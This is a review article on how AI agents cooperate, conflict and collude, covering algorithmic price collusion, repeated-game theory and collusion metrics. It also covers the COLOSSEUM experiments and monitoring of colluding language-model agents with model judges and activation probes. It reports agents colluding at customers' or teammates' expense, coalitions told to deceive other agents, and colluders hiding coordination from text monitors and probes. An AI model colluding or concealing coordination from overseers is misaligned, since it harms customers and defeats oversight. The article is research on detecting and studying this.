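# Conflict, collusion and cooperation among interacting AI agents: what the research shows

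## What conflict, collusion and cooperation between AI agents mean

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions toward a goal over several steps. When several agents act in the same market, codebase or game, what each one achieves depends on what the others do. They may work together (cooperation), get in each other's way (conflict), or work together against somebody else (collusion). In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for two competing firms and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not send each other messages, and their instructions did not suggest colluding. Both still quickly arrived at prices well above the competitive level, which benefited the firms at their customers' expense.

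### The basic terms

"AI agent" now usually means a program driven by a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text and, when it has tools, takes actions. Agents cooperate when they act so that the group does better than it would if each pursued only its own immediate gain. They collude when their cooperation harms a third party or breaks the rules they are supposed to follow. They conflict when their goals clash and they impede or damage each other, even though a settlement would leave them all better off. They miscoordinate when their goals are compatible but their actions don't fit together, as when two people in a corridor both step to the same side.

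*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three "failure modes", which are miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It sorts them by how far the agents' goals agree and by whether the people who set up the system want the agents to cooperate. When people want cooperation, agents with the same goal can miscoordinate and agents with different goals can fall into conflict. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market.

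They define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly overlapping goals that the agents could have replaced with one better for at least one of them and worse for none. (Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.) This includes wars and lawsuits, but also several fleets fishing a lake empty without ever attacking each other.

They ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the extra training. The training made a clash very likely, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen elsewhere. It does show that agents with a shared goal can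 still fail when there are two good ways to reach it and each agent has learned a different one.

More capable agents should miscoordinate less, since they can communicate and predict what the others will do. Hammond and colleagues do not expect the same improvement with conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' incentives, and greater skill may make the outcome worse. Even agents that faithfully serve their principals (the people or organisations they act for) can come into conflict if those principals want incompatible things.

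### One act, two descriptions

Suppose two sellers hold their price at 10 when competition would have pushed it down to 6. By the definitions above, they cooperate, because each gives up the quick profit from undercutting the other and both earn more as a result. They also collude, because their customers pay 4 more for every item. Both terms describe the same act, but calling it collusion takes into account the customers' interests as well as the sellers'.

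Markets are the standard example, but the same thing can happen wherever someone relies on agents not cooperating. Hammond and colleagues point out that several proposals for making AI safe depend on this, because they have one model check or attack another's work. If the checker approves bad work, the two models may be cooperating well, but the person relying on the check has lost its protection. Whether a high rate of cooperation in an experiment is good therefore depends on who else it affects.

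Economists divide collusion into explicit collusion, which the parties agree on in messages, and tacit collusion, which they reach only by observing and reacting to each other's actions. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission's competition department, notes that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, and that lawyers might do better to call it tacit coordination. AI agents make the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion even less clear, because it is hard to say what "intent" means for a simple trading program, and agents may pass information in forms that nobody would recognise as a message.

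Researchers also disagree about how much evidence is needed to call an outcome collusion. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) insist that a supracompetitive price (one above the price sellers would reach if they competed in a single round) is collusion only if there is also a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. Fish and colleagues use a looser definition, under which supracompetitive outcomes count as algorithmic collusion whenever learning algorithms produce them without human design.

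A good argument supports the stricter usage. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs restricted output and so raised prices. Programs with no memory of past actions restricted output even more, although they had no way to punish a rival. They may simply have failed to learn how to compete. A collusion index, which places observed profit on a scale from full competition to monopoly, would be high in either case. Customers pay the same either way, but a firm would soon replace a program that prices high by mistake, while it has every reason to keep one that prices high because doing so is profitable.

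### What makes the failures likelier

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failures and which depend little on the agents' exact goals:

- information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, which leaves room for deception and for bargains that fall through;
- network effects: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group;
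- selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits;
- destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or they use binding commitments as threats;
- emergent agency: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone;
- multi-agent security: several agents together open the way to attacks that a single one would not.

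The list is incomplete and has some overlap, as its compilers say. It was also partly a forecast when it appeared, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, described most of these dynamics as still to come.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory of cooperation starts from one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. The chapter *Repeated Games* instead uses two firms bidding for business, which is closer to the subject of this report. Each firm bids high or low without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, the first number is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

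| | B bids high | B bids low |
|---|---|---|
| A bids high | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A bids low | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B bids high, A earns 3 by bidding high and 5 by bidding low. If B bids low, A earns 0 by bidding high and 1 by bidding low. A does better by bidding low in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both bid low and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both bid high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), any payoffs will do if they keep this order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1) and the payoff for cooperating alone (0).

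Both firms bidding low is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single party gains by changing its own. The game is also the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The dilemma hurts the fleets on the lake, but it helps whoever has to pay the two firms because it keeps the bids low.

### When repetition sustains cooperation

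The argument for bidding low assumes that the firms meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, each firm also has to consider how its rivals might respond to a low bid in later rounds.

Let each firm follow a crude rule: bid high until the other firm bids low, and from then on bid low for ever. Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round counts against the same payoff now. One can equally read δ as the probability that there will be a next round. A firm that keeps bidding high earns 3 in every round, which is worth

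3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A firm that breaks ranks earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Staying in line pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiply both by (1 − δ), and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. Hence

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a firm gains by defecting today. The denominator is the lone defector's payoff minus the payoff under retaliation. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, so no firm has a reason to defect. At δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to prevent defection.

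A threat works only if the firm making it would carry it out. Here each firm would, because once both expect low bids forever, bidding low is each one's best reply. Ivaldi and colleagues say that in markets generally, retaliation must cost the deviator enough to deter it, and the other firms must find it in their interest to retaliate.

The result depends on the game having no known last round. If both firms know that the game ends after round 100, neither has any future profit to lose by bidding low in that round, so both do. But then nothing either does in round 99 can affect round 100, so they bid low there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little difference between long games of fixed length and games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium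 is named, had already doubted in his comments on Flood's draft that human players would reason backwards through a hundred moves, and he described the rule of permanent retaliation as an equilibrium for games with no fixed end.

### The same algebra in a market

Ivaldi and colleagues apply the argument to sellers of an identical product with identical costs. If such sellers competed in a single round, each would undercut the others until the price fell to cost and profit to zero. Suppose instead that *n* of them charge the monopoly price and split the monopoly profit, which we can call π. Each then earns π/*n* per round. A seller that shaves its price slightly takes the whole market, and so nearly the whole of π, for one round. After that the others retaliate by pricing at cost for ever, and it earns nothing. Holding the price pays if

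(π/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, that is, if δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

This is the earlier formula with π as the temptation, π/*n* as the reward and 0 as the punishment. The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five, whatever the size of the market. With a discount factor of 0.6, two sellers could keep the monopoly price, but three would have to sell at cost. More sellers make collusion harder because each earns a smaller share of the profit by colluding and has more to gain by undercutting the others.

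This derivation requires only that each seller can see the others' past prices and expects a price cut to bring retaliation. The sellers don't need to exchange messages.

Ivaldi and colleagues express the threshold as an interest rate. Two sellers can collude as long as the rate per period is below 100 per cent, and three as long as it is below 50 per cent. By the same formula, the limit for five sellers is 25 per cent. Software can reprice every day or every hour, and no firm faces an interest rate of 25 per cent over so short a period. In the bare model, impatience would therefore hardly ever stop a handful of automated sellers from colluding. Real markets have other obstacles, such as new sellers who enter when prices are high, unequal costs, rivals' prices that are hard to observe, and the difficulty of settling on one price without discussing it.

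### Why the theory cannot predict the outcome

A high price can last, but it may never come about. Bidding low in every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the players are. Results in game theory known as folk theorems show that many outcomes in between are equilibria too. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simple version in which sufficiently patient players can use the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain forever any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another, in which for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium where the players cooperate in exactly that fraction of rounds. In the market model, sellers above the threshold can sustain the monopoly price or any lower price down to cost. Ivaldi and colleagues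 concede that theory does little to predict which of these an industry will settle on, or whether it will collude at all.

Salcedo argued in a 2015 paper, discussed by Calvano and colleagues, that optimised pricing algorithms must end up colluding. His proof assumes that each algorithm can occasionally read the others' code while the others stay fixed, which few real sellers can do. When programs all learn at once, there is no general guarantee that they will settle into stable behaviour, because the best strategy for each one changes as the others learn. Data from real markets are of limited help, since collusion is hard to recognise in prices and firms seldom disclose their software. Researchers therefore build agents and observe how they behave in simulated markets or games.

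The results may depend on the kind of agent. The older experiments mostly use programs that learn by trial and error, especially by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation, for example "charge 8 when both of us charged 10 last time". Each entry estimates the profit from that action, including later profits. After every round, the program moves the entry for the action it just took slightly toward the sum of that round's profit and the discounted value of the highest entry for the new situation. It usually picks the action with the highest entry, but occasionally tries one at random. It starts with no information about markets, and the programs of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach stable behavior.

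An agent built on a language model is already trained before it sets its first price. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each round the agent received instructions in ordinary English, up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own notes from the previous round. It then wrote out its reasoning, new notes and a price. The model itself stayed the same throughout, and only the text it was given changed. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the agents reached high prices well before the end. This removes an old reason for doubting that algorithmic collusion could matter in practice, which was that algorithms would take longer to learn than any firm would accept. Unlike Q-learning programs, however, these agents are sensitive to wording, and changing a few phrases in the instructions moved prices substantially. Because the model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, it may also start with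 ideas about price wars that a Q-learning program could learn only by taking part in them.

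## How researchers measure the three behaviours

The simplest measure is the cooperation rate, the share of all moves that are cooperative. In the bidding version of the prisoner's dilemma, this is the share of bids that are high. The rate doesn't show who gains from the cooperation. Suppose firm A always bids high and firm B always bids low. Half of all bids are high, and A earns 0 per round while B earns 5. If both firms bid high in the first half of the game and low in the second, the cooperation rate is still 50 per cent, but each firm earns an average of 2 per round. Researchers must also decide in advance which moves count as cooperative, which is much harder when agents write code or negotiate than when they choose between two bids.

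Researchers can measure group welfare, the total or average payoff of all the agents, without such labels. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games from Google DeepMind, scores agents by their average payoff. Researchers also measure conflict by how far the agents' total payoff falls short of the best they could have achieved. But miscoordination causes the same kind of shortfall. Two drivers who block an ambulance because they learned different rules waste as much time as two who refuse to give way. Researchers therefore also have to know what the agents were trying to do.

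When agents share a resource, the result can depend on when the experiment stops. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the fleets leave behind doubles by the next year, up to that limit. Fleets that take 50 tonnes a year can go on forever. Fleets that try to take 60 empty the lake in the third year, after catches of 60, 60 and 40. By then they have caught 160 tonnes and the other fleets only 150, so the fleets that emptied the lake would score higher on total catch. Researchers therefore also record how long the resource survives. Survival time is not enough on its own either, because fleets that caught nothing would get a perfect score.

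### The collusion index and the price lift

In a market, a high total payoff for the sellers may be just what their customers have reason to fear. The collusion index therefore places the sellers' profit between two benchmarks:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If competitive profit is 100, monopoly profit 150 and observed profit 135, the index is 35/50 = 0.7. To calculate the competitive and monopoly profits, the researcher must know the sellers' costs and how demand responds to prices. In a simulated market, the researcher sets these. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), for example, uses a market with a cost of $1 per unit, a competitive price of $1.473 and a monopoly price of $1.925. Real firms rarely publish equivalent cost and demand figures.

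Averaging an index over several sellers can hide differences between them. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) gives the example of two sellers whose indices are 0.1 and 0.1, 0 and 0.2, or −0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.1 each time, although in the last case one seller earns less than it would under competition. Other ways of averaging give unequal outcomes a lower score. Averaging the square roots and squaring the result still gives 0.1 for 0.1 and 0.1, but only 0.05 for 0 and 0.2. The paper acknowledges that the choice of method is subjective.

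Price lift is the percentage by which the price exceeds the competitive price. Researchers can calculate it without a monopoly benchmark, and it is closer to what customers notice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a lift of about 22 per cent for two patient language-model agents and about 10 per cent when a patient agent faces a short-sighted one.

Researchers cannot convert a price lift into a collusion index without knowing the market. For example, two imaginary markets each have two sellers with no costs. In Market 1, a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 30 − 2p + r units. In Market 2, it sells 130 − 8p + 3r units. The competitive price is 10 in both markets, and all the sellers charge 12.2.

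| | Market 1 | Market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 10 | 10 |
| Monopoly price | 15 | 13 |
| Price charged | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Price lift | 22% | 22% |
| Share of the way to the monopoly price | 44% | 73% |
| Competitive profit per seller | 200 | 800 |
| Observed profit per seller | 217.2 | 841.8 |
| Monopoly profit per seller | 225 | 845 |
| Collusion index | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The lift is the same, but the sellers in Market 2 have far less left to gain. The index is also higher than the fraction of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price that sellers have covered, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. With straight-line demand and equal prices, sellers who have covered a fraction *x* of that distance have an index of 1 − (1 − *x*)².

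Comparisons between papers have the same problem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also reports a 36 per cent lift for three patient agents. In the market with the $1.473 competitive price, the monopoly price is only 31 per cent higher, so a 36 per cent lift there would mean that the sellers had priced above the monopoly level and were giving up profit. The index also does not measure the harm to customers. In Market 1, it would be 0.69 whether the sellers charged 12.2 or 17.8, because they would earn the same profit at either price.

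### High prices without collusion

Researchers can't tell from either number how the price came about. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) models two sellers that cannot collude but whose prices still rise repeatedly to the monopoly level. The sellers don't communicate, care only about current profit and cannot plan a punishment. Each tries to forecast its rival's price and weighs whether that price is constant or moves with its own.

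Small random shocks move the two prices independently. Occasionally the shocks coincide and both prices rise together, so each seller infers from its data that its rival follows its lead. In Market 1, a seller that expected its rival to match any price would expect to sell 30 − 2*p* + *p* = 30 − *p* units at a price of *p*. Its best price would then be 15, the monopoly price. As both sellers raise their prices, each confirms the other's belief. Near the monopoly price, the correlation between their prices fades, and the sellers undercut each other back down to the competitive price. To an outside observer, this looks like a cartel that broke up in a price war. Cho and Williams conclude that joint price rises are not evidence of collusion without other support, such as inside knowledge of the algorithm.

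To test for collusion, researchers usually force one seller to cut its price and see whether the others punish it, as the stricter definition of collusion requires. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues punished the price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. This test can miss cases too. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices forever without any punishment scheme. With language models, researchers can also read the agents' written reasoning. The patient agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* wrote about avoiding price wars. But the reasoning may not determine the price, so some researchers replace it and check whether the price changes.

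Passing the punishment test would not make the conduct illegal under American law, which requires an agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) quotes the US Supreme Court's description of tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful". It proposes a test on data from the algorithms to take the place of the evidence of communication used in ordinary cases.

### Colosseum: collusion inside a team

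A team that is meant to cooperate has no competitive or monopoly price to serve as a benchmark. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, get around this by giving the team a task with a known scoring formula. Each agent controls certain decisions, and the formula assigns a score to every possible combination of them. The team's job is to find the combination with the highest score. (Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimisation problem.)

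In one setting, the agents act for software engineers who divide up a list of tasks. They discuss the list for several rounds, and then each claims one task or none. Each claimed task raises the score, and urgent tasks raise it more. The work a task requires lowers the score, and lowers it more if the agent lacks the skill or the time. The score also drops if two agents claim the same task. The other settings involve hospitals that schedule patients and share supplies, and people arranging meetings.

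Overall regret is the difference between the best joint score and the one the team actually reached:

regret = *F*(best combination) − *F*(chosen combination).

The framework defines a group of agents as colluding if its choices push this regret above some threshold. When nobody can compute the best combination, researchers instead compare the team's result with what it achieves under the same rules without collusion.

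To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, which is the extra reward it could have had by switching to its best available action while all the others kept theirs. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the coalition's members. If the members' average regret is 1 point and the outsiders' is 4, the advantage is 3.

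The hospital setting shows why researchers need to measure both overall regret and coalition advantage. Some coalitions included the agent that distributes scarce supplies. When told to profit quietly, these coalitions usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed at the level of honest teams, so overall regret alone would not have revealed the collusion. When told to damage the joint result even if they lost out themselves, they raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own members also lost out, so this damage would be missed by measuring only coalition advantage.

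The main experiment tested whether agents start colluding when nobody asks them to. The researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel, described as neutrally as the public one, and left everything else unchanged. They ran each of 19 language models ten times with the channel and ten times without it. In a further condition, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

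With the private channel and no instruction to collude, the coalition's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel made no difference. The paper's appendix puts the average change at +0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are compatible with no effect. The abstract's claim that most models show a propensity to collude is therefore too strong. But when another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, its ratings rose by 0.51 on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

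One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant gain in advantage when the researchers extended its test to 50 paired runs. But they had picked it because its effect was already large, and they treat the result as exploratory.

Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude in their messages but then often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. The plan may be too hard to coordinate, or other agents may already have claimed the tasks it needs. But colluding agents built on the model Kimi K2 failed to take better options even when they moved first and those options were still open. Anyone who monitored only the messages would overestimate the damage such agents do. Sometimes, though, a coalition gains an advantage while its messages look innocent.

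Even the rise in the ratings is open to question. In one of the paper's examples of a private exchange, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplication, as a good colleague would. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having another channel.

### Another model as judge

In Colosseum, GPT-5.4 rates each transcript by answering three questions. The first is whether collusion occurred, and the other two are about attempts to tamper with other agents' decisions and attempts to deceive and manipulate those agents. The rating is the average of the three answers. This method is inexpensive and works on any conversation, but the ratings depend on which model is the judge. They fell when the researchers used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano.

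To check the judge, three people rated 36 of the transcripts. They agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and much less on deception and manipulation (0.51). The judge matched the consensus of two raters about as well as the third rater did. With only 36 transcripts, though, the check could easily have missed a moderate difference between the judge and the human raters. The low human agreement is also a problem, because the judge can hardly be more reliable than the human ratings it is checked against.

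A judge can also detect only what is in the text. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to push through a particular option. In 57 per cent of the attempts, none of the colluders argued for that option in public before the vote. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen case of collusion a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two model judges scored 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it. A trivial rule that checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.99 after the vote. A judge that reads the whole record may therefore be relying only on the result of the vote.

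### Detection from inside the model

As a language model reads and writes, it computes numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to use these numbers to detect some property of the model, such as whether it is lying. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attach a probe to every agent and combine the results into one verdict on the group. Using their benchmark, NARCBench, they train the probes on committee discussions and test them on different tasks. In one of these, agents play blackjack and secretly pass information about the cards through public signals. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more on this task with each of four models, whereas a Claude Sonnet judge that had been shown examples of the training discussions caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

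The probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being instructed to. Rose and colleagues suggest that probes trained on instructed collusion may not fully capture the uninstructed kind. Text monitors may also do badly in these settings. In one of them, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Mohsin and Rahman point to the data used to train such probes, in which every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction along with a note that they had decided to refuse. The NARCBench method could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained on examples that included refusers separated the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction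 and the private messages from what the model read. In a second task and with two other models, the score fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

The decision to join in seems to leave some trace in the model's internals. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents one identical prompt, let each choose whether to join in, and trained a probe on those choices. The probe scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. It still detects attempts poorly. Even with the instruction present, it caught only 45 per cent of them at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of honest groups. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally give outsiders.

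### Threats to validity

A language model's training text almost certainly included the prisoner's dilemma and the standard advice on how to play it. An agent that cooperates until its partner defects may therefore be weighing its payoffs or repeating that advice. Researchers can investigate this by changing the payoffs while keeping the story the same. If a firm that bid low while the other bid high earned 2 instead of 5, each firm would do best to bid high whenever it expected the other to do the same. An agent that still bid low on the grounds that defecting always pays would have recognised the story without taking account of the new payoffs.

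Results also change with the wording of the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five versions, and the colluders succeeded in 69 to 91 of 200 attempts, depending on the version. A more aggressive prompt doesn't necessarily produce more collusion. In Colosseum, Kimi K2 agents gained a larger advantage when plainly instructed to maximise the coalition's reward than when openly encouraged to deceive and manipulate. The result of an experiment with a single prompt may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the model.

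A thousand runs of one model show precisely how that model behaves under the tested conditions, but they are not like a thousand human subjects and give little evidence of how another model would behave. Nakamura and colleagues therefore treat the model as the unit of analysis in their main comparison. Even so, the 19 models are not fully independent, since developers train on overlapping text and release several versions of the same system. Most of the Colosseum teams consisted of copies of one model, which may coordinate more easily than different models do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that language-model agents did not sustain high prices against Q-learning programs.

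Finally, an agent may notice that it is in a test. It could then behave better than usual, or play along with what looks like a game about collusion, so the results could err in either direction. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure this, though they used interactive tasks modelled on real work, which earlier research links to less awareness of being tested. Knowing about a monitor can also affect results. Das and colleagues, whose work Mohsin and Rahman discuss, warned colluding agents that a probe was watching them. The probe still ranked colluders above honest agents almost as well as before, but it caught fewer of them at a fixed alarm threshold.

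## Simulations with agents trained by trial and error

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Each match lasted 200 rounds, with the same payoffs as for the two bidding firms (5, 3, 1 and 0). Tit for Tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for Tat won again, although the entrants knew it was the program to beat. It can never outscore its opponent in a single match, and it would have come last among programs that always defect. It won on total points because it cooperated with most of the programs it met, while the more aggressive ones lowered each other's scores.

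People wrote all of Axelrod's programs, so the tournaments tested human ideas about the game. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) start without a strategy. Whether they end up cooperating depends on their rewards, how they learn and the partners they train with.

### Learned behaviour in social dilemmas

A player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates by choosing one of two given moves, but a fishing crew has to cooperate through many small decisions and may first have to learn how. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two simple video games in which cooperation also takes many decisions and has to be learned. Their agents were small neural networks that knew no language and learned one game from scratch, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still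 use this type of game.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for one point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed time. The agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to keep the other agent away from the apples. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, trained the agents for 40 million steps and counted how often they fired. The agents became aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were very plentiful, the agents had no reason to fire, since one agent could not have collected them all.

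In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are within it. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised the bonus for a joint capture or increased that distance. Some learned to meet first and then hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

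Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks' greater ability to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. A payoff table wouldn't have predicted the difference, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

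The trained agents defected more in both games when they gave more weight to later rewards, although such patience favours cooperation in the theory of repeated games. In Gathering, this is probably because firing takes time now and brings extra apples only later.

Two later games, Harvest and Cleanup, let the agents ruin the resource itself. In Harvest, apples grow back at a rate proportional to the number of apples still nearby, so a group that strips an area bare gets nothing more from it. (*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a game with this rule but calls it Gathering.) In Cleanup, apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more by picking apples and leaving the river to the others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*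 (2018), found that agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games. Groups did better when the researchers changed the rewards so that agents also lost points for earning much more or much less than the others.

In most of these experiments, the agents trained and played with the same partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained agents in one group and then tested them in games with unfamiliar agents that had learned separately. Because other agents' behaviour is part of an agent's environment, each new set of partners makes a new test, and reinforcement learning can produce the partners with little human labour. The researchers built more than 80 such tests, covering social dilemmas, reciprocity, resource sharing and the division of tasks. The tests revealed weaknesses in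 standard training methods that the training scores had not.

*SocialJax* (2025) is a newer evaluation suite for the same kind of dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) deals with incentives that must keep working when the game's rewards change. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often learning programs and people cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The most detailed recent evidence on what agents learn about cooperating comes from simulated sellers, and much of it concerns the problem of unfamiliar partners, as in Melting Pot.

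### One step of Q-learning

The simulated sellers mostly use Q-learning. After every round, the program corrects one entry in its table of expected profits:

new entry = old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry for the new situation − old entry).

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the entry, and δ is the discount factor. Calvano and colleagues used 0.15 and 0.95 in the experiment they examined most closely. In their market, two sellers that both charge 1.78 earn 0.323 each per round, and earning this forever is worth 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46. Suppose that both charged 1.78 last time, and that a program's table has 6.46 for charging 1.78 again and 6.50 for cutting the price to 1.58. (The profits below follow from the market's demand formula, while 6.50 and 6.10 are invented.)

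1. The program picks the higher entry and cuts its price to 1.58.
2. It takes customers from its rival, which still charges 1.78, and earns 0.355.
3. In the new situation, the program charged 1.58 last time and its rival 1.78. The best entry for this situation is 6.10, which is worth 0.95 × 6.10 = 5.795 after discounting.
4. The cut has therefore turned out to be worth 0.355 + 5.795 = 6.15, which is 0.35 less than the old entry.
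5. The program lowers the entry by 15 per cent of the difference, to about 6.45.

The next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the program will keep its price, because 6.46 is now the higher entry.

The result depends on the 6.10 entry. This entry will be low if the program has learned that its rival answers a price cut with a low price. It may also be low because the program has rarely been in that situation, or was last in it when the rival was still choosing prices at random. The program can't distinguish these cases.

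The program tries random prices in a share of rounds that shrinks over time. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, this share is still 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and falls to about 2 per cent after a million. Each table has 3,375 entries (15 possible prices in each of 225 situations), and the program updates only one entry per round.

### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

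The two sellers in this market offer similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. In every round, both choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and they remember only the previous round's prices. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and a session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but seldom reached the monopoly price.

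They then took one combination and changed the market.

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two sellers (baseline) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |

The last figure is close to full competition, because the gaps between the available prices can produce an index of about 0.12 on their own. The index was also low when the programs had no memory and so could not respond to a price cut. Together, these results are good evidence against the idea that the programs had merely failed to learn to compete, since such a failure should not depend so much on patience and memory. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the index rose slightly again at even lower discount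 factors. Calvano and colleagues attribute this rise to the discount factor's side effect on learning speed.

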